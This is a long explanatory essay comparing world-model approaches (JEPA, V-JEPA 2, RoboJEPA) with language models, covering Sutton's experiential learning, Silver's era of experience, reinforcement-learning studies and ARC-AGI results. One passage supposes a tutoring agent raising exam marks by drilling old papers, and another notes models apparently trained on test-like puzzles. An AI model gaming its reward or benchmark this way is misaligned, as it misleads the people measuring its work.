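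This deals with uncertainty that doesn't matter. But a robot that nudges a tall glass may need to account for the chance that it could fall either way, and a predictor like Assran and colleagues' gives only one next state. *VJEPA* (2026) describes a version, called variational JEPA, that predicts a range of states with probabilities. According to the survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), researchers have so far tested it only in theory and in toy experiments.

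Because the encoder is free to leave things out, it could leave out everything. If it gave the same list of numbers for every video, the predictor would always be right and the penalty would be zero, but the system would have learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse. To prevent it, Assran and colleagues used two encoders during pretraining. The first receives a video with patches missing, and the predictor predicts the abstract states of the missing patches. The second receives the whole video and provides the correct answers. Its weights are a slowly moving average of the first encoder's weights, and training never adjusts them directly to reduce the penalty. This removes the easiest route to collapse, which is to simplify the answers until any prediction fits them.

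A newer method, SIGReg, adds a penalty unless the states of different inputs spread out evenly in all directions, which a constant state doesn't do. Yet Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026), in *H-JEPA*, found another kind of collapse that SIGReg doesn't prevent. They used DROID, a collection of videos of remote-controlled robot arms in many different places. Within a clip the arm moves but the room stays the same, which makes the room easy to predict. The encoder learned to record the room and ignore the arm, and the planning score fell to zero. Zhang and colleagues solved this by also training the system to work out which action came between two successive states, which it can't do without keeping track of the arm. The easiest things to predict may therefore be the ones a planner doesn't need, so researchers have to give the encoder another reason to record the rest.

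### What the robots have done

Assran and colleagues pretrained an encoder of about a billion weights on more than a million hours of internet video and a million images. They then froze the encoder and trained a predictor of 300 million weights on under 62 hours of DROID, without labels for which clips showed successes or what the operators were trying to do. The resulting model, V-JEPA 2-AC, controlled robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the data. They compared it with Octo, a controller trained by imitation on over a million robot recordings and then on all of DROID. Each figure averages ten trials in each laboratory.

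| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

Each figure comes from 20 trials, so small differences mean little. V-JEPA 2-AC did better at picking up and placing a cup than at merely grasping one, probably because of luck or a difference in the set-up. The larger gaps are more convincing, and they support LeCun's claim that a system can learn useful physics mostly by watching. V-JEPA 2-AC learned without next-token prediction and without text in pretraining, but it still relied on people, since the videos included YouTube tutorials and human operators had steered the robot arms.

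The same team tested planning with Cosmos, a video-generating model trained on 20 million hours of video. Planning each action took four minutes with Cosmos, against 16 seconds with V-JEPA 2-AC, and the robot never succeeded in picking up and placing an object using Cosmos. The team may not have got the best out of a rival to its own system, and Cosmos was so slow that they could try only 80 candidate actions per round instead of 800. Still, at four minutes per action, a robot takes over an hour to move a cup, which fairly illustrates how slow planning is when a model has to predict a whole video.

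V-JEPA 2 can also anticipate people's actions to some extent. In one test, a small network on top of it used video of someone cooking to predict what the cook would do one second later. The correct action was among its top five guesses 39.7 per cent of the time, averaged over the different actions, up from 27.6 per cent for the previous best system, which used a large language model. V-JEPA 2's accuracy fell when it had to predict further ahead.

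The robot results depended on a lot of help. For picking and placing, Assran and colleagues gave V-JEPA 2-AC three photographs, showing the gripper holding the object, the object near its destination, and the finished task. The program switched from one photograph to the next after a fixed number of steps. They also tried several camera positions by hand until one worked. In the test against Cosmos, the planner looked only one action ahead. Planning further ahead is difficult because the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially and errors accumulate from one prediction to the next.

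LeCun criticizes language models for that second difficulty. *World Models*, a survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), lists compounding prediction errors among its field's persistent problems. A robot can limit these errors by observing the result of each action and making a new plan, much as a coding agent reads an error message and tries something else. Neither gets this feedback while it is still imagining a long plan.

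In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) tackled the problem in training. Their model, also from Meta, trains partly on its own predictions, so it learns to predict from slightly wrong states. When they trained models in this way to predict only two steps ahead, larger ones were not reliably better at reaching around an obstacle in simulation, and one with 300 million weights beat one with a billion. When they trained on ten steps and used sharper images, performance rose steadily with the computing power used in training.

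The largest RoboJEPA predictor has 8 billion weights. It learned from 15,022 hours of robot video, almost as many hours as the four-year-old in LeCun's example has been awake, although some of the video shows the same scene from several cameras. On a real arm, given a single photograph of the finished task, it grasped an object in 67 per cent of attempts, lifted one in 50 per cent, and picked one up and placed it elsewhere in 27 per cent. V-JEPA 2-AC did much better at picking up and placing objects. The tests differ, but much of the gap is probably because V-JEPA 2-AC was also given photographs of the intermediate steps.

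Zholus and colleagues also tested π0.5, a vision-language-action model, meaning a robot controller built on a model pretrained on images and text. It took instructions in words and did best at picking and placing, the task on which RoboJEPA did worst. It succeeded 53 per cent of the time on that task, but only 5 per cent at grasping and never at lifting. They suspect that the word "lift" was rare in its robot training. These results don't show that either approach is better in general, and Zholus and colleagues warn against comparing the systems directly because they differed in both their training and how they received their goals.

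RoboJEPA does answer one doubt about LeCun's programme, namely whether such models improve predictably with size, as language models do. Zholus and colleagues used models of up to 2 billion weights to forecast the prediction errors of the 4- and 8-billion versions, and the forecasts were accurate. The same curve suggests that a larger model would gain little more from their data, and they expect further progress to need more varied recordings of robots acting. Such recordings are scarce, which is awkward for an approach that appeals partly because video is plentiful.

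The newest work on LeCun's approach returns to an idea in his 2022 proposal, planning at several levels of detail. Someone planning a trip to Paris thinks about the train before the walk to the door, and doesn't think about leg muscles at all. Zhang and colleagues, some of them at AMI Labs, the company LeCun founded after leaving Meta, stacked several JEPAs. Each level takes steps twice as long as the one below, so a third-level plan needs a quarter as many predictions as a first-level plan to cover the same time, and errors have fewer chances to build up. The top level plans towards the final goal, and its first predicted state becomes the goal of the level below.

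Zhang and colleagues tested this on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The higher levels kept information about the robot's location but not the position of its legs, without being explicitly trained to do so. Success rose from 18 per cent with one level to 73 per cent with three, and the planner needed less computing power. A version that planned over several timescales but used the same abstract state for all of them did only about half as well, so varying the level of detail mattered too. With a fourth level, success fell to 63 per cent. On real-robot data, they only compared the planned movements with recordings of what human operators had done, and they name control of a physical robot as a next step.

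How a system divides up a scene also seems to matter. *Slot-JEPA* (2026), which organises its predictions around objects, completed 86.1 per cent of a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, compared with 35.2 per cent for V-JEPA 2.1, an updated version of Meta's model. On placing an object, Slot-JEPA scored 76.7 per cent and V-JEPA 2.1 scored zero.

The longest task any of these systems has completed on a real robot so far is moving one object from one place to another. Clearing a table takes dozens of such moves, in an order that depends on what is in the way. The systems also take their goals as photographs, so someone who wanted a bedroom tidied would first need a photograph of it tidy. Both Assran and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues propose linking their models to language so that people can state goals in words. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, go further and argue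 for combining world models with language models, because world models make predictions that obey physics but are weak at handling open-ended meaning and breaking a large task into parts, which language models do well. If they are right, language models would remain part of a general system, even if LeCun is right about planning.

### Brown's reply

Adam Brown, a physicist who works on AI at Google DeepMind, defended language models in a public debate with LeCun, which Pioneer Works published as *Deep Thoughts of Artificial Minds*. When asked whether these models understand anything, Brown said yes and LeCun said "sort of", according to TeamDay's *Do LLMs Understand?*.

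Brown mainly argued that a simple training goal doesn't limit a system to simple abilities. Evolution selects only for leaving offspring, and it produced brains. Similarly, a network may have to develop ways of reasoning to predict tokens well. As evidence, he cited Mathematical Olympiad problems that were not in the training data, and studies that traced the unprogrammed pathways a network uses to do mathematics. He saw no sign that improvement from more data and computing power was running out.

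LeCun complained that language models need far more data than a child. Brown replied that learners should be judged by how capable they eventually become. A cat learns to walk within a week and a human baby takes about a year, but nobody concludes that the cat is more intelligent. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, needed to play far more games than any human grandmaster, but it reached a superhuman level. LeCun took the same example as proof that computers learn chess badly.

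AlphaZero fits both Brown's point about efficiency and LeCun's point about planning. It could choose moves by looking ahead because its makers had given it the rules of chess, which are a perfect world model. It could also easily play millions of games, which isn't possible with real dishes. Brown's argument is therefore strongest where practice is easy to get or text is plentiful, and it doesn't explain how a robot would get enough practice in a kitchen.

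Neither man's argument settles whether today's agents already predict the results of their actions. LeCun told an audience at Brown University in April 2026 that almost none of them can, and that acting without such predictions might be dangerous. But for a language model, the result of an action is often more text. Its training data contains many computer commands followed by their output, and a model that predicts that output well has predicted what the command does. LeCun's own definition of a world model doesn't require visual input, and the survey by Zidan and colleagues includes a category for world models made only of language. Part of the trouble is the term "world model" itself. In an article by 蒋 (2026), *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute describes it as a label for everything current AI lacks.

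The same article describes a 2024 experiment with a language model trained on turn-by-turn directions for New York taxis. The model gave sensible routes but did badly when it had to detour, which suggests that it had learned the routes without learning a dependable map of the streets. By contrast, Frieder's agent on ARC-AGI-3 in effect built a world model in words during the game by keeping files of confirmed and rejected rules. A perfect score on that benchmark, such as the one Faisal reports for GPT-6.2 Astra, would be hard to get without anticipating the effects of one's moves. However, the games offer only a few possible moves at a time, and nothing changes while the player thinks.

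Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, compared the two approaches directly on a game whose rules they had written in ordinary language. They turned the rules into a simulator and trained agents in it by reinforcement learning. These agents won about 79 per cent of their games. Language models that worked from the text won 11 per cent, and they made illegal moves and lost track of the state of play. But the trained agents had practised in the simulator, so the test doesn't separate the benefit of a world model from the benefit of training. The world model also came from text, and a language model that writes code could build a similar simulator.

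Alaswad and colleagues accept that language models contain some knowledge of how states change, but they object that nothing in next-token training forces this knowledge to be consistent. Nothing forces an agent to use it before acting either, whereas LeCun's planner can't choose an action without first predicting its result. This difference is small for a coding agent that can read an error message and restore the old file, but much larger for a robot about to wash a dead man's cardigan, which it can't undo.

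## Learning from experience instead of from people

LeCun would have a machine learn how the world works mostly by watching recordings, many of them of people, and then use what it has learned to plan. Sutton has a more basic objection to starting from recordings of what people did. A learner can't tell from a recording whether someone did the right thing, and he thinks learning requires that information.

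### Goals and ground truth

Having a goal is central to Sutton's definition of intelligence. He doesn't count next-token prediction as a goal, because it changes nothing in the world. He told Patel that without a goal there is no right thing to say, and so no "ground truth" to check the system's output against. He even denies that text supplies a prior, because a prior is an initial guess about the truth, and he thinks imitation never defines what the truth is.

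This last step is the weakest, because knowledge can serve a goal that comes later. A student who has memorised how good doctors talk to patients hasn't learned what counts as recovery, but what she memorised becomes useful once she starts treating people and sees who gets better. Something similar happens when reinforcement learning follows pretraining. Sutton accepts that a model searching for a proof has a goal of a kind, but he treats mathematics as a special case because a system can compute the consequences of a mathematical step, whereas it has to learn those of an action in the world.

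Patel objected that a language model does make predictions, and that training corrects them when they are wrong. Sutton answered that the model predicts what a person would say, not what the world will do in response, and that a surprising response doesn't change the model. His first claim goes too far, because text also records results, such as the output of computer commands. The second is true of a deployed model's weights. Khurram Javed, Sutton's former student and now his business partner, compares this with people who lose the sense that reports the position of their limbs. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he says they can't walk at first, but relearn over two or three years by watching their feet.

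Sutton also thinks imitation is a poor description of how people learn. Nobody can show a baby which muscles to move. Javed points out that if he copied the exact movements of Sutton's tongue and throat for "Paris", he would make a different sound, so every speaker has to find the movements by trying. But a child who tries out sounds until one matches her mother's "Paris" still gets her target from her mother.

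### The bitter lesson

The historical part of Sutton's argument has had the most influence. In *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay from 2019, he wrote that over 70 years of AI, researchers had repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helped for a while, but they then lost to people who used general methods, such as search and learning, and much more computing power. AI researchers once called these "weak methods" because they use only general principles. The program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 won mainly by searching enormous numbers of positions. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained hand-written knowledge about words and the vocal tract.

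Many people read the essay as an argument for ever larger language models, but Sutton told Sequoia Capital in 2026 that these models are both a positive and a negative example of its lesson. He said they let developers turn huge amounts of computing power into ability, but once developers run out of internet data to train on, human knowledge limits what more computing power can achieve. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, most of the computing power spent on a language model also goes to running it after training, when its weights no longer change.

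The historical examples don't fully support Sutton's argument. Chess and Go programs could generate their own data, but the winning speech systems learned from recordings that people had transcribed, and the winning vision systems from pictures that people had labelled. Their success shows that learning works better than hand-written rules, but not that learning from experience works better than learning from human data. Sutton himself claims less for the lesson than some of his readers do. He told Patel that it is an observation about one period of history and needn't hold for the next 70 years.

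He and Javed have a separate reason for expecting it to hold, which they call the big world hypothesis. The world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains other agents of similar complexity. An agent's knowledge is therefore a rough approximation, which it has to keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in. For the same reason, Sutton calls it "a big mistake" to rely on synthetic data, which programs generate to supplement human text. Javed's example is a drone that finds its way by echoes, like a bat. An expert would have to work out what suitable training data should look like before anyone could generate it, whereas the drone could learn by flying and listening.

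Sonya Huang, a partner at Sequoia, replied that some self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation and do well. Javed answered that engineers have to find and fix each mismatch between the simulator and the road. He said he would rather have an agent build its own simulator and correct it from experience.

The hypothesis is a good argument for continuing to learn indefinitely, but it has little bearing on where to start. Advice on where to look is more useful to a learner when the world is too big to explore. Javed seems to accept this, since he said that developers can do as much pretraining as they want and that the big disagreement is over what happens afterwards.

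### Oak Lab and the problem of forgetting

In July 2026 Sutton and Javed left Keen Technologies, an AI company founded by the programmer John Carmack, to start Oak Lab, according to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*. When he announced the lab, Sutton called current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and said they need new ideas rather than adjustments, as quoted in The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. In November Javed announced an investment of undisclosed size led by Sequoia, Radical Ventures and Amplify Partners, according to Nichols (2026), *Richard Sutton’s Oak Lab receives investment from Radical Ventures, Sequoia Capital*.

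The lab's first problem is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses old knowledge as it learns something new. As a toy example, suppose a program predicts the delay on a drive to work by adding up a weight for each condition: 10 minutes for rush hour, 10 for rain and, so far, nothing for roadworks. It correctly predicts 20 minutes for a rainy rush hour. One dry morning there are roadworks during rush hour, and the delay is 30 minutes instead of the predicted 10. Ordinary training splits the missing 20 minutes equally between the two weights involved, so rush hour goes up to 20 and roadworks to 10. The program now gets the new case right, but it predicts 30 minutes for a rainy rush hour instead of 20.

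The usual remedy is to train on large batches that mix many kinds of examples. Javed says the makers of the coding tool Cursor do this with their autocomplete model, collecting data from many users before each update. But this doesn't help someone who wants to teach a model one thing about her own work. Oak Lab wants its systems to learn from a single stream of experience without storing or replaying data.

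Sutton proposes two changes. One is to give every weight its own step size, which controls how far the weight moves in response to an error, and to have the network learn these step sizes. If the rush-hour weight has been reliable for years, its step size will be close to zero. The roadworks weight then accounts for the whole 20 minutes, and both predictions come out right.

The other change is continual backpropagation. Ordinary backpropagation, which traces an error back to the weights responsible, starts from random weights that gradually become less varied. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, including Sutton, trained networks on thousands of tasks in a row, each requiring them to tell two kinds of picture apart. With ordinary backpropagation, accuracy fell from 89 per cent on an early task to 77 per cent on the 2,000th,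 about what a simple linear model achieves. Continual backpropagation regularly replaces a few of the network's least useful units with new random ones. The new units' outgoing connections start at zero, so they don't affect the network's output at first. Networks trained this way kept learning new tasks well.

However, this experiment measured how well a network learned each new task, not how much it forgot of the old ones. Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", but he also says he hopes to combine the two changes properly over the next couple of years. Javed adds that developers couldn't apply the methods to an existing language model and would have to train a new one from scratch, because a network has to learn its step sizes along with everything else. They could train it on text, so if Oak Lab succeeds, one result could be a language model that keeps learning.

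The rest of the plan concerns abstraction. The abstract of Sutton's 2025 talk *The Oak Architecture* describes an agent that keeps inventing features of its situation and setting itself subtasks based on them. For example, a robot might notice that holding a cup is a distinct state, practise reaching it, learn what usually follows, and then plan with "pick up the cup" as a single step. LeCun's stacked predictors have the same purpose. Sutton and Javed's long-term target is an agent with a trillion weights that runs on 20 watts. Javed admits that this is impossible with current hardware, since memory for that many weights would probably use more than 20 watts by itself.

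### The era of experience

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, has gone further than Sutton in putting this idea into practice. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argued that AI was moving from an era of human data to one in which agents learn mainly from the results of their own actions. They expected the data from this experience to eventually far exceed everything people have written. Their example was AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs from human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker.

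Silver and Sutton also want to change where rewards come from. If an expert scores cake recipes by reading them, the system can't learn to make a cake whose recipe the expert doesn't appreciate. The reward measures how the cake turned out only if someone eats it and says whether it was tasty. Silver and Sutton count the eater's answer as experience, so people can still provide rewards under their proposal, by judging results instead of plans.

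For a goal like "improve my fitness", "Welcome to the Era of Experience" suggests a neural network that turns the request into a reward based on measurements such as heart rate, sleep and steps. Feedback on the user's satisfaction would then correct the network over time. The proposal is sensible, but it brings language back in. To connect "fitness" with resting heart rate, the network needs information about what people mean by the word, including that changes in heart rate caused by a fever or a pill don't count, and neither do steps the user didn't take. Text is the obvious source of this information. The system could learn it from users' complaints instead, but it would need a lot of them.

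Silver and Sutton's deeper worry is that a system trained on human thought will inherit its mistakes. An agent trained on the ideas of 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on the ideas of 300 years ago might use Newton's mechanics. People needed experiments to move from one way of thinking to the next. But the physicists who replaced Newton's mechanics had learned it first, so they could recognize which measurements were strange.

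Silver left DeepMind in January 2026 to run the London company Ineffable Intelligence. In April it raised $1.1 billion at a $5 billion valuation, according to Kahn (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind, InstaDeep*. Huang and Lin describe the company's plan in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, written for Sequoia, which also invested in Ineffable. The company plans to build a "superlearner" that discovers all its knowledge through its own experience, from basic movements to intellectual breakthroughs, without pretraining. This plan is stricter than the 2025 paper, whose main example began with human proofs. It also has little in common with Oak Lab's 20 watts. In June, Ineffable chose Google Cloud to supply its computing power, using Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence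 bet on Google Cloud*.

### Finding the first reward

Patel agrees that most future learning will come from experience, but he doesn't think a system can start there. Reinforcement learning can do nothing until some attempt earns a reward. Suppose a task has one correct answer, 20 tokens long, and the system chooses each token from a vocabulary of 50,000. A system that guesses at random succeeds with probability

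(1/50,000)²⁰ ≈ 10⁻⁹⁴

If pretraining gives each correct token a probability of 0.9, the figure becomes

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

One attempt in eight then earns a reward. Even a mediocre prior is far better than random guessing. With a probability of 0.5 for each correct token, about one attempt in a million succeeds, which takes a lot of compute but is possible. Real questions usually have many acceptable answers, but random guessing would still fail unless there were an implausibly large number of them.

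Sutton's standard answer to rare rewards is temporal difference learning. The agent learns a value function, which estimates how well things are going, and treats a rise in the estimate as a reward. A chess player who captures a piece becomes more confident of winning, and that increase immediately reinforces the capture. The method helps greatly once an agent has some experience of winning and losing, but an agent that has never received a reward has nothing to learn the estimate from.

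A better reply is that an agent can learn from more than reward. Sutton told Patel that an agent learns its model of the world from everything it senses, with reward as a small but crucial part. An agent could therefore learn what its actions do before it ever succeeds, and then plan its way to a first success. Feedback from the environment along the way matters a lot. If the environment signalled each correct token, the random guesser would need at most 50,000 tries for each of 20 tokens, or a million in all. A robot gets such feedback when it pushes a cup and sees it move, but a system typing random tokens in answer to a maths question gets none.

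This calculation is also the best support for Patel's comparison of human data to fossil fuel, which he took from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, because text gets a learner to the point where rewards are common enough to learn from. But Sutton fears that a network that starts from text may keep habits that hold it back later. The comparison misses this risk, since a solar panel works the same whether or not a coal-fired factory made it.

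### Go, StarCraft and Minecraft

DeepMind tried both approaches on the board game Go. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of strong human players from 30 million positions, then improved by playing against itself. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one. In *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero without any human games. It began with random moves, and after three days of self-play it won 100 games to none against the version that had played Lee. AlphaZero later used much the same method for chess, shogi and Go.

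The result is a success for Sutton's view, since the program trained without human games ended up stronger. But the 100–0 score exaggerates how much the human games held its opponent back, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network and training method. AlphaGo Master was a fairer opponent, since it used nearly the same method but started from human games. After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat it 89–11. Master also used hand-designed descriptions of the board, so even this match doesn't isolate the effect of the human games. Patel argues that AlphaGo was already superhuman, and that human data stops helping at sufficient scale but doesn't do much harm.

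AlphaZero also never had the problem of getting a first reward. When two equally bad players meet, one of them still wins, so a random player wins about half its games (ignoring draws). The program plays against itself, so its opponent improves as it does and rewards stay common. Self-play solves the 10⁻⁹⁴ problem for two-player games, but it doesn't obviously help with writing a program or repairing a tap.

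Even some two-sided games are too hard to learn this way. StarCraft II has exact rules and a clear winner, but each player controls many units and may need to carry out a plan for several minutes before it brings any advantage. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached the level of the best human players in 2019, first learned from recordings of human games. When the researchers trained it without those recordings, it was far weaker. Kahn notes that three of Ineffable's new co-founders worked with Silver on AlphaStar, so they know this difficulty first-hand.

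A program learning to play Minecraft can't get easy wins against an opponent. To get a diamond, it has to cut wood, craft a series of tools, find and smelt iron, and dig deep underground. In *Video PreTraining* (2022), Baker, Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI paid people to play for about 2,000 hours and recorded their keystrokes. A network trained on these recordings learned to infer which keys players were pressing from video alone, and the researchers used it to label 70,000 hours of gameplay from the internet. A second network learned to imitate that play and then improved by reinforcement learning, until it found diamonds in about 20 per cent of ten-minute games. A network given the same reinforcement learning without having seen people play never learned to gather wood reliably.

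Three years later, *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) presented Dreamer, an agent that found diamonds without any human play to copy. Dreamer learned a world model from its own actions and practised inside the model's predictions, as Sutton recommends. Each run used a single graphics processor and lasted up to 100 million steps, or about 58 days of game time.

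Dreamer still had help, though it was less obvious. The researchers rewarded it for each of 12 milestones on the way to the diamond, such as the first log and the first iron pickaxe, and that list is human knowledge about how to play Minecraft. They also made blocks break faster, because an agent that acts partly at random rarely holds a button down long enough to break one. And Dreamer could craft a tool with a single command, whereas the OpenAI agent had to drag items with a mouse. The experiments therefore show that a good world model can replace a great deal of imitation, as long as someone provides rewards close enough together for the agent to find, but they don't show that either approach is better.

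Hafner has since gone back to human data. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), he, Yan and Lillicrap gave a later version of Dreamer the ordinary mouse and keyboard controls and trained it on about 2,500 hours of recorded human play, without letting it practise in the game. This version found diamonds in 0.7 per cent of games. They chose this set-up partly because a robot often can't practise safely by trial and error.

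### Where the rules run out

The successful programs all had exact rules and easy access to practice, as AlphaZero did. They could also start afresh after every failure, and the game showed clearly whether they had won or found a diamond. Sutton makes part of this point himself when he says that in games like Go and in mathematics, the system already has a model of what each step will do. He told Sequoia that nobody had yet built a system that learns such a model and then plans with it, though he said there was probably a counterexample. DeepMind's MuZero is one, which learned to plan in chess, Go and Atari games without the rules being available to its search. Javed narrowed the claim to systems that plan with abstractions they have discovered themselves, a claim that is easier to defend.

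But MuZero needed a separately trained network for each game, and Patel asked whether this was a limit of learning from reward. Sutton didn't think so. He said that a person lives in one world, where chess and Atari are just different situations, and that DeepMind had not tried to build one agent for everything. He did concede that the field has few automatic methods for transferring what a network learns in one situation to another, and that modern deep learning uses none of them.

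Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning never moved from closed problems with exact rewards to open ones whose rewards seem ill-defined. Their example of a Spanish tutor, rewarded according to its student's exam results, shows how hard that move is. The results might take six months to arrive, and they would depend on the student's job, sleep and Spanish-speaking relatives as well as the lessons. The tutor can't reset the student to try a different method. It might also raise her marks by drilling old exam papers without teaching her to order a coffee. More computing power wouldn't shorten the six months. A tutor that starts with what teachers already know about teaching Spanish needs far fewer students, and this advantage is greatest where practice is slow and expensive and the measure of success is poor.

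### Does reward add anything new?

Reinforcement learning that starts from a language model might add new abilities or merely bring out those the model already had. Yue, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025) by giving models many attempts at each problem. Models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than the pretrained models they came from when each had one attempt, but fewer when each had hundreds. The training had made good answers more likely, but it had also made the models' answers less varied, so they no longer found some solutions.

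This seems to support Sutton's suspicion that the human data sets the limit, but allowing hundreds of attempts favours the pretrained model. If it has a 2 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 99 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Some of those successes are also lucky guesses. Wen and colleagues (2025) counted only answers reached by sound reasoning, and found that reinforcement learning then kept its advantage on competition mathematics even with many attempts.

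Longer training also makes a difference. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. It learned to solve some kinds of puzzle that the starting model had failed however many times it tried. The gains were largest where the starting model had been weakest, and small where it was good. The starting model had already learned from a stronger model's answers, so this wasn't learning from scratch either.

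In long tasks, it is also hard to distinguish making an ability more reliable from adding a new one. If training raises the chance of getting a step right from 2 to 90 per cent, the model could arguably do it all along. But for a task that needs ten such steps in a row, the chance of success rises from about 10⁻¹⁷ to 35 per cent. Nobody could have found a solution by repeatedly sampling the pretrained model, so for practical purposes the ability is new. However, the tasks in all three studies had answers that a program could check, and a model can't build up reliable steps in this way when nobody can tell whether a step was right.

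## Have language models hit a limit, and have they held back other research?

If language models are a dead end, they should keep failing at some tasks however much developers improve them. Calling them a detour implies that they took money and people that would have achieved more elsewhere. For several years, the critics' best evidence of a dead end was a set of coloured puzzles that people find easy and language models could hardly solve.

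### What the ARC puzzles measure

Chollet introduced the first ARC puzzles in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), along with his definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. The definition accounts for the learner's starting knowledge, the amount of practice, and how far the new tasks differ from familiar ones. He doesn't measure skill itself, because developers can raise it as much as they like by building in knowledge or adding training. If one person learns to juggle in two hours and another in twenty, they end up equally skilled, but the first is the better learner. Chollet likewise distinguishes the program that trains a network to play a game, which may be intelligent to some degree, from the finished network, which is only a record of what that program learned.

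A fair comparison also needs equal starting knowledge. Chollet's puzzles therefore rely only on what some developmental psychologists call Core Knowledge, a small set of assumptions that people seem to be born with, such as that objects hold together and don't vanish, that some things move in pursuit of goals, and that inside differs from outside. The puzzles contain no words, arrows or pictures of familiar things.

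Each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of grids with cells in up to ten colours. A single rule, such as filling every closed outline with red, turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 has the same format but combines several rules, so a puzzle takes people about five minutes instead of 30 seconds. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games in which the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and has at most seven kinds of action. The player gets no instructions and has to discover even what counts as winning.

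The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, scores the games by how few actions a player needs, as it explains in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The score for one level is

score = min(1.15, h/a)²

where h is the number of actions a typical successful person took and a is the number the AI system took. A system that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 per cent, which makes blind trial and error almost worthless. Later levels count for more, and unfinished levels score zero.

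The foundation says humans can solve 100 per cent of the games. Ten members of the public tried each one, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. So the average person may not be able to solve them all.

### How the scores rose

The table combines human results from *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) and *ARC-AGI-3* with scores from ARC Prize's *Results* and other reports. The contest and the leaderboards use different hidden sets of puzzles, so small differences between their scores mean little.

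| Test | People | An early result | Best by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Two testers scored 97% and 98% | GPT-3, 2020: 0% | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | At least two testers solved each puzzle | Winner of the 2025 contest: 24% | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | At least two of ten testers finished each game | Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026: 0.5% | 100%, or 81.2% under standard conditions |

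Progress on the first test was slow. Four years after GPT-3, GPT-4o solved 5 per cent of the puzzles, according to a comment by Chollet that Willison (2024) quotes. The winner of the first contest, in 2020, had solved about 20 per cent without a language model, using a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 75.7 per cent, and 87.5 per cent with about 172 times as much computing power. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* called this a genuine breakthrough and denied that it was only brute force.

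Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose much faster, from 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 to 99.9 per cent for GPT-6 Astra in September, though The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two figures come from different test set-ups. In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. A second set-up, called a provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra 62.7 per cent in the standard set-up and 99.9 per cent with the adapter. OpenAI's earlier *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that two such settings tripled GPT-5.6's scores.

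Some of the early failures were therefore due to a lack of memory, not an inability to learn. People remember their reasoning between moves, so testing with the adapter is arguably closer to how the human testers worked. Even in the standard set-up, the best score rose from 7.8 per cent in July to 81.2 per cent, which Faisal reports for Claude Fable 5.2.

With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure even after AI systems could finish the games. People were still cheaper. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while the human testers received about $13 for each game they tried and $5 more for each one they finished. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the tests, found that systems with similar accuracy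 could differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency.

It is harder to say whether Astra is intelligent by Chollet's definition, because the definition also takes prior knowledge and practice into account. Astra learned each game from very few moves, but it had already trained on far more material than any person has read. Some of that material may also have resembled the tests. When the foundation checked Google's Gemini 3 on ARC-AGI-2, the model used the puzzles' usual number codes for colours, which the prompt had not mentioned. The foundation suspects that the leading models had trained on many similar puzzles, whether or not their makers intended it. It therefore made ARC-AGI-3's hidden games unlike the public ones.

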